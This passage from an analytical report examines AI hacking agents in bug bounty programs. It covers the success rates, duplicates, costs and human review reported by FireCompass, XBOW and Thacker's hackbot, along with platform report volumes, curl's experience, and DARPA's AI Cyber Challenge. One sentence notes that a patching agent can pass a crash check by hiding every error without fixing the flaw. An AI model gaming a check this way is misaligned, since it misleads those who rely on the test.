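Software did most of the work before staff reviewed the findings. It collected newly published targets, which FireCompass prioritised because fewer people had searched them. Separate agents then mapped each target, attempted attacks and produced a proof for each candidate finding. Fixed rules blocked out-of-scope addresses and, by default, any action that would change or delete data. FireCompass paid for one review shift a day instead of three.

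FireCompass blamed this shift for many of its duplicates. It argued that competitors reported the same flaws "minutes or hours" earlier because its real findings had to wait for a reviewer, and that more reviewers would have helped it more than a smarter agent. If so, human review reduced the number of accepted reports, although it may have raised the share of submitted reports that were valid.

If one shift of reviewers worked eight hours every day and the agent produced findings evenly around the clock, a third of the findings would get immediate attention and the rest would wait 8 hours on average. The mean delay would be about 5 hours and 20 minutes, plus any backlog. Two more shifts would have prevented only the duplicates that someone else reported while the agent's finding waited for review. FireCompass did not publish the times of the original reports. If many were filed days or weeks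 before the agent's findings, extra reviewers would have made little difference.

It is also unclear what the $5,000 monthly budget covered. The press release says it paid for AI models, cloud computing and human oversight, whereas the longer account calls it a compute budget. FireCompass pointed out that $5,000 is less than a junior penetration tester earns in a month. A daily review shift takes at least one full-time person, so the budget seems too small to have covered both that person and the computing, unless the shifts were short or the reviewers were paid from other funds. At face value, the quarter cost $15,000, or about $790 per accepted report. That is probably a lower bound, since it doesn't appear to include the engineers who built the agent.

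### How much filtering the Thacker hackbot needed

Thacker, who hacks under the name rez0, built his agent with JD, a full-time cardiologist known as xssdoctor. Both were already experienced bug bounty hunters, and each had spent about a year writing "skills" (reusable instructions) for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Thacker's skills covered broad searches for targets and flaws on servers, and JD's covered the code that runs in a visitor's browser.

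Thacker (2026), in *we built a hackbot*, gave outcomes for 126 vulnerability reports from the first half of the year, sent to HackerOne programs, Google's own bug bounty program and some companies directly. Programs had accepted or were still reviewing 77, marked 35 as duplicates and closed 14 as Informative or Not Applicable. Thacker counted the first two groups as real, which gives 112 of 126, or 89%. He called this amazing for a system that "two guys point at a target and walk away from". But the 77 include reports still in review, so the 89% assumes that programs will accept all of those.

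JD, who wrote the post's account of the project, also gave error rates from before submission. About 80% of the agent's raw findings were false. The pair then added a second agent whose only task was to disprove each finding, and the false share fell to about 60%. These rates make it possible to estimate how much filtering was left. If the 112 real findings came out of the same process, and neither the second agent nor the people discarded a real one, the numbers work out as follows:

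| Stage (estimate) | Real | False | Total | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | 112 | 448 | 560 | 80% |
| After the second agent | 112 | 168 | 280 | 60% |
| Reports sent | 112 | 14 | 126 | 11% |

On this estimate, the second agent removed 280 of the 448 false findings (63%). Something else then removed 154 of the remaining 168 (92%). The post doesn't describe this step, but HackerOne's rules require a person to confirm every finding, so people probably did most of it. The pair may also have improved the agents over the five months, so that fewer false findings reached them. Either way, the 89% applies to the filtered reports, and the agents alone would have been right about 40% of the time.

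The true number of rejected findings may be much higher than 154. At one point, the pair's dashboard held thousands of findings. Even if it held only 2,000 and 20% were real, that would be 400 real findings, far more than the pair reported. Some of the thousands were presumably repeats, or real but too minor to report.

Human filtering also mattered for the account's reputation. If programs close every false report as Not Applicable, an account with no bounties needs about 42% of its reports to be valid to gain reputation. Without the filter, the pair's rate would have been 40%.

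The pair's second agent was a language model, whereas XBOW's validators were mostly ordinary code, so XBOW's reviewers may have had much less to remove. But newer agents report many flaws that code can't easily test. In Shinobi's breakdown, 62 of the 161 flaws (39%) let a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier, while only 6 were cross-site scripting. Shinobi's software validated each finding before its staff checked it by hand, but Shinobi has not published how many findings the staff rejected.

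### Replacing human steering with engineering

The pair's first attempt at full automation is the closest thing in these records to a comparison of an agent with and without steering. They took skills that had found real flaws when run on their own machines, connected them into a cloud system in about three hours, and let it run. Eight hours later, the system had spent a quarter of their token budget (the text they had paid the model to process), and nearly all the findings they checked were worthless.

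They attributed the difference to steering. When they worked by hand, they redirected the agent if it was wasting time on an unpromising page, or told it to retry a request. Nobody did this for the cloud version. The comparison was not controlled, because the targets and the computing environment may have differed, and the pair gave no success rate for their manual work. Still, it is evidence that an agent that appears autonomous can depend heavily on small human interventions.

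Much of their later work turned those interventions into software. They streamed the agent's full activity into a chat channel to see where it went wrong. They found that it stopped after about 20 minutes on each target, usually at the first plausible explanation for a failure, so they made it run in loops that generated follow-up tasks. That led it to spend hours on targets with almost nothing to find. Another agent, the orchestrator, then decided in place of a person whether a target deserved more time. It also sent encouraging messages to the hacking agent.

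JD credited solving a login problem with a bigger jump in quality than any smarter model or better skill. Without an account, the agent mostly found duplicates and minor issues. Many websites block automated logins, particularly from cloud computers, and at one point the system used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. The pair dedicated one physical computer with an ordinary browser to this task. An agent there logged in, refreshed sessions before they expired, and passed them to the cloud agents. Critical findings then became much more common.

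The other agents needed similar help from their operators. Shinobi's staff entered each program's scope, exclusions and testing limits and created accounts where the agent couldn't register by itself.

In some of the 126 findings, people also took part in the attack themselves rather than only giving the agent a target. Thacker's most prominent example is the takeover of a portal that Google uses to manage partner companies. It started with a key from a database he had built during earlier research. The pair then registered a lapsed internet domain to gain access as a partner company, and Claude Code found how to give an account full administrator rights. Thacker credited all three with the result.

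Both engineering and a newer model contributed to the improvement. JD wrote that the agents only sped up the pair's own work until Anthropic released Claude 4.6, when the agents began finding flaws independently. He and Thacker changed the model, the loops, the second agent and the login system over the same few months, so their record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Thacker gave no total cost, but he wrote that a skilled hacker can spend hundreds of dollars on tokens to earn thousands in bounties. The bounties he named for his own hackbot total about $53,000, the largest being $15,000. Some may have been shared, and the list is incomplete. The total is still more than the $40,000 that a sceptical LessWrong post gave as the upper limit for XBOW's bounties, although XBOW submitted over eight times as many reports. Many of XBOW's reports went to programs that pay nothing.

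### What a duplicate shows

FireCompass and Thacker both counted duplicates as real findings. This raised FireCompass's success rate from 12.7% (19 accepted reports out of 150) to 51.3% (77 out of 150, including 58 duplicates). Thacker argued that a duplicate "is not a miss" because the bug was real and someone else had reported it first.

Duplicates are usually valid findings, but some repeat rejected reports. HackerOne's points reflect the difference, so they could provide a rough check on how many duplicates were valid, but neither operator published them. FireCompass assumed that another researcher had always reported a duplicate flaw first, but the organisation may have found some of these flaws itself.

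A duplicate report of a real flaw shows that the agent can find that kind of flaw. It doesn't make the software safer, because the organisation already knew about the flaw. Someone also still has to read the report. Whether duplicates should count as successes therefore depends on whether the aim is to measure the agent's skill or its usefulness to the program.

Duplicates also give a partial comparison with other researchers, because they show flaws that both the agent and someone else found. But they leave out the flaws that others found and the agent missed, which are needed to judge what people could add. They also don't show whether the earlier reporter was a person or another agent.

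The share of apparently valid findings that were duplicates was 75% for FireCompass, 32% for XBOW, 31% for Thacker and under 20% for Shinobi. A high share suggests that the agent searches where others search or reports too late. FireCompass's share is surprising because its software favoured newly published targets. Competition may explain part of it, as HackerOne reported record submissions in March 2026, up 76% in a year. Many operators also use the same few AI models, which may lead their agents to the same flaws.

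People may be able to reduce duplicate reports by giving agents a way to log in. Once the Thacker hackbot had this access, it searched parts of websites that fewer automated tools can reach.

### The operators side by side

| Operator | Period | Reports | Accepted | Duplicate | Informative or Not Applicable | Cost | Stated human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | To June 2025 | 1,044 | 433 | 208 | 245 | Not published | Reviewed findings before submission |
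| FireCompass | April to June 2026 | 150 | 19 | 58 | 55 | About $5,000 a month | Reviewed findings in one shift a day |
| Thacker | First half of 2026 | 126 | Up to 77, including reports in review | 35 | 14 | Not published | Built the system; final review not described |
| Shinobi | To August 2026 | Not published | Over 80% | Under 20% | None, according to the company | Not published | Set the scope, created some accounts, checked every finding, reported mostly high and critical flaws |
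| HACKBOX | October to December 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The XBOW and FireCompass rows leave out reports that were still open, 158 and 18 respectively.

The totals in this table aren't comparable, because the operators worked for different lengths of time, with different AI models and on different programs. Shares of accepted reports have the same problem, and they also depend on how many reports are still open.

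The share of decided reports that programs closed as Informative or Not Applicable is somewhat more useful, because it leaves out open reports. It was 42% for FireCompass, 28% for XBOW and zero for Shinobi by its own account. For Thacker it was 11% if programs had decided every report, and about 16% if half of the 77 were still open. These percentages cover only the reports that people let through, so they reflect the whole team more than the agent. They also depend on the choice of programs, since some exclude far more kinds of flaw than others.

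FireCompass and Shinobi both had a person check every finding before submission, but their shares are at opposite ends of the range. Shinobi's staff also held back most findings below high severity, which probably removed many reports that programs would have closed as Informative. Only Thacker's post gives enough detail to estimate how many findings people rejected.

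## What bug bounty platforms and maintainers record

Operators choose which of their results to publish. The platforms and software projects that receive bug reports also see failed reports from every sender, so their records are a useful check on operators' claims. However, they usually don't know whether the sender found a flaw alone, with some help from AI, or by leaving an agent to run unattended.

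### Report volumes in 2026

Four platforms announced large increases in 2026. HackerOne's figures come from Lee, and those for the crypto platforms HackenProof and Immunefi come from Ng (2026), *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. The figures for Standoff Bug Bounty, owned by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, come from *Баги от ума* in the newspaper Kommersant.

| Platform | Period in 2026 | Reports received | Compared with |
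|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | July to September | No total given | Up 22% on the previous quarter and 130% on a year earlier |
| HackenProof | July to September | About 6,100 a month | 2.4 times the number in December 2025 |
| Immunefi | January to September | No total given | Up 136% on a year earlier |
| Standoff | January to September | 18,400 | Up 126% on the whole of 2025 |

The percentages use different baselines, so they don't show which platform grew fastest. Standoff compares nine months with twelve, which understates its growth. HackenProof compares a quarterly average with a single month.

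Like Lee, HackenProof dates the turning point to February 2026. It credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could work through larger codebases and work for longer. But *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that submissions to Wordfence, a company that pays for flaws in WordPress software, began to rise in October 2025. Node.js received more low-quality reports over the winter holidays than its team could handle. The February models probably accelerated a rise that had already begun.

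According to Lee, the growth was greater in public programs than in private ones, and it was greatest in programs that include open-source code, partly because many researchers run AI scanners on the same code and send the same findings.

HackerOne (2026) reports in its annual *Security Research Report* that the number of valid reports awaiting a fix grew 131% between 2024 and 2026, although the average time to a fix fell from 135 days to 62. An operator's low share of Resolved reports may therefore reflect a program's backlog more than the quality of the reports.

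### More accepted reports, but a smaller share

Standoff is the only one of the four with published totals for both received and accepted reports. Between January and September 2026, it accepted 4,700 of the 18,400 reports it received, or 25.5%. It accepted 3,200 in the same months of 2025, so the number of accepted reports rose by 48% (calculated before rounding).

Kommersant didn't give the number of reports received between January and September 2025, which is needed to calculate the equivalent share for that year. But the growth figure implies about 8,140 reports (18,400 / 2.26) for the whole of 2025. The first nine months can't have had more than that, so the accepted share was at least 39% (3,200 / 8,140). If reports arrived evenly over the year, about 6,110 came by the end of September and the share was 52%.

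Some of the 2026 reports were probably still awaiting a decision, in which case Standoff accepted more than 25.5% of the reports it had decided. The last column below shows what share of the 2026 reports would have to be pending for the fall to disappear, assuming Standoff had decided all the 2025 reports.

| Reports received, January to September 2025 | Accepted share in 2025 | Fall by 2026 | Pending share that would cancel the fall |
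|---|---|---|---|
| 8,140 (the maximum) | 39% | 14 points | 35% |
| 6,110 (if they arrived evenly) | 52% | 27 points | 51% |

The accepted share therefore fell by at least 14 percentage points unless there was a large backlog. The range would change somewhat if Standoff counts reports by the date it accepted them, because some of the 4,700 would then have arrived in 2025.

The additional reports were much less likely to be accepted. Standoff received at least 10,260 more reports than in the same months of 2025 and accepted 1,500 more, so it had accepted at most 15 for every 100 additional reports. Alexander Kolesov, who runs penetration testing at the Russian company Innostage, told Kommersant that people from other fields now type requests like "hack the site" into AI tools and submit the output to platforms. That would explain the low rate, although Standoff has not published a breakdown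 of reports by the submitters' experience.

Even so, accepted critical and high-severity reports rose 68%, from 792 to 1,334, so the growth wasn't limited to minor flaws.

HackerOne's staff have given three different accounts of how the share of valid reports has changed. In April 2026, HackerOne announced that about 25% of findings were confirmed as exploitable, a rate that had held steady. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, later said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that valid reports made up a smaller share. She said submissions to bug bounty platforms had grown 2.8 times since January 2025, while valid reports had grown 1.9 times. In November, Lee wrote that the signal-to-noise ratio was improving. All three accounts could be true if the share fell after April and then began to recover, but "exploitable" and "valid" may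 also be different measures.

By Sprague's figures, submissions had grown to 2.8 times their January 2025 level by the time she spoke and valid reports to 1.9 times, so the valid share fell by about a third. The additional submissions were half as likely to be valid as those in January 2025 (0.9 / 1.8). She added that a growing share of reports awaited a decision or more information. That alone would account for the fall if almost none were pending in January 2025 and about a third were pending when she spoke.

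Sprague did not count duplicates as valid, but FireCompass and Thacker counted them as real findings. An operator's success rate can therefore be far higher than a platform's even if the reports are equally good.

### What changed at curl

curl is an open-source program for transferring data, with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has written about its vulnerability reports for years, and his description of them changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026.

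In May 2025, curl began asking every reporter on HackerOne whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent "AI slop". Stenberg wrote, as quoted by Willison (2025), that the project had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. By January 2026, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news article excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Those reports may have concerned ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

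In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. Ten days later, Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of January, in "an attempt to reduce the *terror reporting*". Since 2019, the bounty had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

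The project also left HackerOne, tried handling reports on GitHub, and returned to HackerOne in March without a bounty. By then the reports had improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, that almost every report now involved AI, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The project confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, the same share as in 2024 or slightly more.

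Curl had stopped paying bounties at the same time as the AI tools improved. Stenberg mainly credited the tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he pointed out that HackerOne had done almost nothing new that could explain the improvement, and that many projects outside HackerOne had seen it too. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026), who is Willy Tarreau, the maintainer of the load balancer HAProxy, gave a similar account of the Linux kernel's security list. The list used to get two or three reports a week, then about ten, and the increase was all slop. In early 2026 it got five to ten a day, most of them correct. Ending the bounty may still have deterred some careless reporters at curl.

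Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimated that even a correct report takes hours to days to process, because someone has to understand the issue and decide whether it is a vulnerability. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reported about ten new submissions a day over a weekend and the days after it. From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called this part of a survival strategy and said the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions from recent years below high severity.

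These reports also suggest that the person who submits a finding often adds little to the search. Tarreau noted that the kernel list now gets duplicates every day, which had never happened before, and that HAProxy can receive the same flaw several days in a row. If people with the same tools keep finding the same flaws, each finding depends more on the tool than on who ran it, though some of these flaws may be easy to find.

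In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email and rated 44 of them low severity. The project had signed up for the scan. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws without it.

### Google, Intel and the new limits

News articles often list curl's decision alongside those of Google and Intel as responses to AI-generated reports. In their own statements, the organisations gave different reasons, or none.

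The clearest statement comes from Google, which stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward program from 1 October 2026. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The program had already begun to require better proof in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* explained that the pause does not cover supply-chain reports or Google's other bounty programs. Google promised an update in early 2027.

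In *ignore the slop*, published the same month, Stenberg (2026) called the AI-assisted reports to curl "typically accurate and correct". The two statements seem to conflict, but both could describe similar reports. If curl still confirmed about 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, the other 85% could be accurate descriptions of ordinary bugs, which a program that pays only for vulnerabilities would call invalid. Google also offered between $100 and $31,337 per finding, while curl paid nothing, so Google may have attracted more people hoping for quick money. Google did not publish a number for "the vast majority".

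In September 2026, Intel suspended a bounty program that had paid between $500 and $100,000, without giving a reason. It opened a new program that its page describes as "a responsible disclosure program without bounties", as quoted in Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program*. Phoronix guessed that AI reports had played a part. Tom's Hardware, in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, doubted that AI had affected hardware and firmware as much as software. Intel's decision is therefore weak evidence about AI.

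On 27 March, HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for flaws in open-source software. In the statement in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne attributed the pause to a surplus of findings relative to the capacity to fix them, and did not mention false findings. Node.js, which had relied on the fund, stopped paying rewards.

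Other programs kept paying but made it harder to submit or earn less:

- GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and sends merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but have no significant security impact.
- Firedancer, which makes software for the Solana blockchain, requires researchers to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if the report is a duplicate.
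- HackerOne introduced its identity check between July and September and, since October, has let customers limit the number of reports their public programs receive.
- HackerOne also reviews reports from researchers with a strong record first, so others wait longer, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine that presents the company's view.

These limits make later statistics harder to interpret. If a program blocks newcomers and its share of valid reports then rises, the researchers who could already submit may not have improved. Lee's signal-to-noise ratio improved after several such changes, so the improvement can't show that AI tools or their users became more accurate.

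### What HackerOne says people do better

Sprague told Help Net Security that AI is good at finding familiar types of bug at scale, while people are better at judging what a flaw means for the organisation. She considered business logic the hardest part of the work to automate because the code may not show what the company intends, such as why a refund needs approval. XBOW's validators can't test for business logic flaws for the same reason. She ranked chaining, which combines several weaknesses into one attack, second because AI models are getting better at it.

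Sprague's evidence comes from HackerOne's summer 2026 survey of 408 active researchers. Of these, 72% named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 85% were building their AI skills. She called this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

HackerOne's survey is weaker evidence for comparing people with AI, because it asked researchers about their own work and didn't measure how agents perform on the same flaws. A researcher who finds more business-logic flaws may have moved away from simple bugs because AI users report those first, or may be using AI to find the logic flaws too. People who gave up bug hunting because they lost their income to agents would not be among the active researchers, and those who remain have reason to describe their work as complex. Respondents also chose to take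 part, and HackerOne's page doesn't give the number of researchers invited.

HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to a large crowd of researchers. If agents could do everything the crowd does, customers could run the agents themselves. Sprague may still be right, but this interest makes independent evidence more valuable.

Stenberg, who has criticised HackerOne and does not sell access to a crowd of researchers, reached a similar conclusion in his October slides. He wrote that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". The reports he receives are polished and often wrong about security. However, he was describing reports to one project, and almost all of those come from people using AI. When such a report mistakes a bug for a vulnerability, neither the AI nor the person supplied the missing context, so the maintainers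 have to. Much of the human judgement that Sprague describes may come from the people who receive the reports.

The software company Elastic has tested whether AI can take over some of that judgement. Its *Agents vs. agents* reports that the company's HackerOne program received more than 1,390 submissions in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Many described features that worked as intended. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports, for instance, described flooding a service with thousands of requests, which Elastic's rules exclude.

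Elastic built an AI system to assess bug bounty reports and compared its recommendations with past human decisions. Staff examined its mistakes on a sample of 300 reports and wrote new rules to correct them. After five rounds, the system's accuracy had risen from 75% to 84%, and its precision, the share of the reports it accepted that people had also accepted, had risen from 52% to 68%. So people can write down some of the context that AI models lack, and software can then apply it. But access control, which concerns what each user is allowed to do, remained the hardest category, and a person at Elastic still decides every case.

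Researchers on HackerOne earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, which Sprague put at 26% more than a year earlier. The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that payouts would be falling if AI were pushing researchers aside. The increase shows that customers still buy findings from outsiders. But programs pay the account that submits a report, whatever share of the work an agent did, so payouts would look the same if those outsiders only passed on what their agents found.

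### Totals without reliable labels

Separating the human share from the AI share would require knowing how each reporter worked. When asked how much of the AI-generated volume was useful, Sprague said she couldn't give a reliable split because it is difficult to tell whether a person, a model, or both wrote a report.

In 2025, HackerOne published one count for hackbots, of 560 valid reports with a validity rate of 49%, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). HackerOne concluded that bots excel at surface-level flaws while people find higher-order ones, but neither number measures the depth of a flaw. Most of the 560 reports may have come from one company, XBOW, which had 433 accepted reports by June 2025. Those were also 49% of its decided reports.

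Wordfence asks researchers whether they used AI. The share of reports with declared AI use rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by spring 2026. Wordfence sees no incentive to lie because it pays the same either way. The total number of reports also grew 453% from October 2025, to about 5.5 times its earlier level, so the 34% with no declared AI use would equal 1.9 times October's total. Unless far more people began working without AI, some researchers probably used it and didn't say so.

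Researchers on other platforms may have stronger reasons to keep quiet about using AI. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an AI hacking tool, classified the policies of 590 HackerOne programs. It found that 131 (22%) ban automated tools, 198 discourage or restrict them, 259 don't mention them and 2 explicitly allow them. The classification is pwnkit's own, and a ban on scanners doesn't necessarily cover asking a chatbot for advice. But a researcher who admits to running an agent on one of the 131 programs that ban automated tools risks losing the bounty for breaking the rules.

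A truthful yes about AI use wouldn't show much about the human's contribution either, because it could come from a researcher who used a chatbot to correct the English in a report, one who steered an agent for a week, or one who forwarded an agent's output unread. The human contribution is large in the first case and could be close to zero in the last.

Suppose experienced researchers send 100 reports in a year and 40 are valid. A year later, using AI, they send 150 and the same share are valid, which makes 60. Newcomers who forward their agents' output send another 130, of which 16 are valid. The total is now 280 reports, 76 of them valid, which matches the 2.8-fold and 1.9-fold growth that Sprague reported. The totals would be the same if there were no newcomers and the experienced researchers had become careless, so that only 27% of their 280 reports were valid. The platforms' figures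 fit both cases. They can show that people and agents together now produce more valid reports and many more invalid ones, but not how much either group of people added to what its agents would have found alone.

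## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a contest with no human at the controls

Bug bounty platforms rarely know how much of a report is an agent's own work. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) barred people from helping once a scored round had begun, so any work done during a round was the agent's own. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. The competing programs, called cyber reasoning systems, had to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The results are a good public record of what such systems can do alone, although people spent up to two years preparing the systems.

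### Rules and scoring

A semifinal in August 2024 cut the contest from 42 entrants to seven, and DARPA announced the results of the final a year later at the DEF CON hacking conference. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from its database, the code of all seven systems and discussions with the teams. Several of these researchers competed on the winning team and others worked for the organisers, so they know the contest well but are not neutral.

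The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and no team used up either budget. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, the systems could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved models and resources for building the systems.

The scored targets were copies of 24 open-source projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, in which the organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system received a code change to examine. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw and tested only whether a system could find real ones. Every scored project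 came with at least one harness, a small program that passes inputs to part of the software so that a fuzzer can test it.

Systems could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the software | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A code change that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether an alert from a code-scanning tool is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
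| Bundle | A grouping of the proofs, patches and assessments that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Points for proofs, patches and assessments fell by half between the start of a challenge and its deadline. A system that immediately proved, patched, assessed and bundled a flaw could earn 16 points, whereas a proof alone earned at most 2. The contest therefore rewarded repair far more than discovery, unlike bug bounties, which mostly reward discovery.

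The organisers also reduced each challenge's total according to accuracy. Team Atlanta, which won the final, gives the multiplier in its account as 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time kept 99.99% of its points, and one that was right half the time kept about 94%. HackerOne's penalty is much harsher. An account that was right half the time and earned no bounties would lose 5 of every 7 points it earned if its invalid reports were closed as Not Applicable. An operator on HackerOne therefore has more reason to pay for human review than an AIxCC team had to build a cautious system.

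### How two systems divided the work

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, included three bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Atlantis-C relied on fuzzers that modify the target program to watch it run, and used language models mainly to write and alter test inputs. Atlantis-Multilang modified the target much less and used models far more, for instance to work out which input format a harness expects. The third specialised in Java.

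Team Atlanta gave the models in its system, Atlantis, three levels of autonomy. Some only helped an older tool, for example by suggesting inputs to a fuzzer. Others made guesses that the system treated as hints, so a wrong guess only wasted time. A few agents explored the code by themselves and tried to write an input that would trigger a flaw. To repair flaws, Atlantis ran several patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks.

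These checks play the same role as XBOW's validators. If an input crashes the program, the flaw is real, and if the same input no longer crashes the patched program, the patch probably works. Team Atlanta calls such patches only "likely correct." An agent can stop the crash without fixing the flaw by wrapping a whole Java program in code that hides every error.

Buttercup, built by the security company Trail of Bits, followed a more fixed plan. Its engineers divided each challenge into small, predetermined steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. Fuzzers searched for crashes, and when they got stuck, models wrote scripts that produced new inputs. To repair a bug, one agent found the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch, and a fourth studied failed attempts. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive models because it expected cheaper ones to handle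 the small steps.

Buttercup spent 53% of its budget on AI models ($21,100 of $39,600), while Atlantis spent only 28% ($29,400 of $103,300) because so much of its budget went to computing for its fuzzers.

To see how far older methods would get alone, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, three times each for up to six hours. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where a random input rarely has the right structure. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Some of these flaws required a valid Excel file or PDF as input, and a language model could read the code, learn the format and write the file. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage mostly to the language models, but they did not measure the models' contribution by switching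 off one component at a time.

### The results and the two sets of percentages

On award day, Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The average patch took 45 minutes.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68% for the same 54 flaws found and 43 patched. An editor's note explains that the contest's administrator recounted the planted flaws and found 63 (54/63 = 86% and 43/63 = 68%). The host of DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from September, still gave the total as 70, so both pairs of figures remain in circulation. The corrected announcement also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. The teams patched 43 of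 the 54 flaws they identified, or 80%.

No single system found all 54 flaws. The table shows how many correct proofs and patches each system produced, calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published. These counts exclude duplicates but may include real flaws as well as planted ones.

| Team | System | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
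|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

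Even Atlantis proved at most 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%. The 86% is the combined result of seven systems with different designs working on the same code. Running all seven costs more than running one but finds more flaws.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 (6 in C and 12 in Java), and every team found at least one. The project's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams supplied 11 patches for unplanted flaws, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws and 12 patches. Carney's slides marked the original count as provisional until the organisers finished reporting the flaws, which may explain the difference. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the software contained, so no success rate can be calculated.

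### What $152 bought

Carney put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and the cost per "task success" at about $152. He defined a success as a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. DARPA's announcement shortened this to $152 "per competition task", which could be misread as the cost of handling one vulnerability.

At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. But the seven teams made only about 430 distinct correct submissions: 203 proofs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and just under 40 assessments. DARPA's $152 average probably counts duplicates. Lacrosse sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw after part of its system crashed. If the organisers counted them all, that one system produced about half of the successes and roughly halved the average cost.

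Dividing the same $359,000 by other totals gives very different prices:

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Success, as DARPA counted | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submission, without duplicates | About 430 | $830 |
| Distinct flaw found, planted or real | 72 | $4,990 |
| Distinct planted flaw found | 54 | $6,650 |
| Distinct flaw patched, planted or real | 54 | $6,650 |
| Distinct planted flaw patched | 43 | $8,350 |

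The table uses DARPA's count of real flaws, 18 found and 11 patched. Each row divides the total cost by the number of one kind of result, so the rows cannot be added together. The total also includes the cost of up to seven systems finding the same flaw. Individual systems spent less per correct patch, about $1,590 for Theori and $3,330 for Team Atlanta.

DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bounty normally pays for one distinct flaw, so the contest's figures in the thousands are a fairer comparison. A bounty also covers the researcher's time, which the $359,000 spent on computing and models does not. The prizes give some idea of the costs that figure leaves out. The seven finalists won $2 million each in the semifinal, and the top three shared another $8.5 million in the final, for a total of $22.5 million, about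 63 times what the systems spent during the run.

### The semifinal a year earlier

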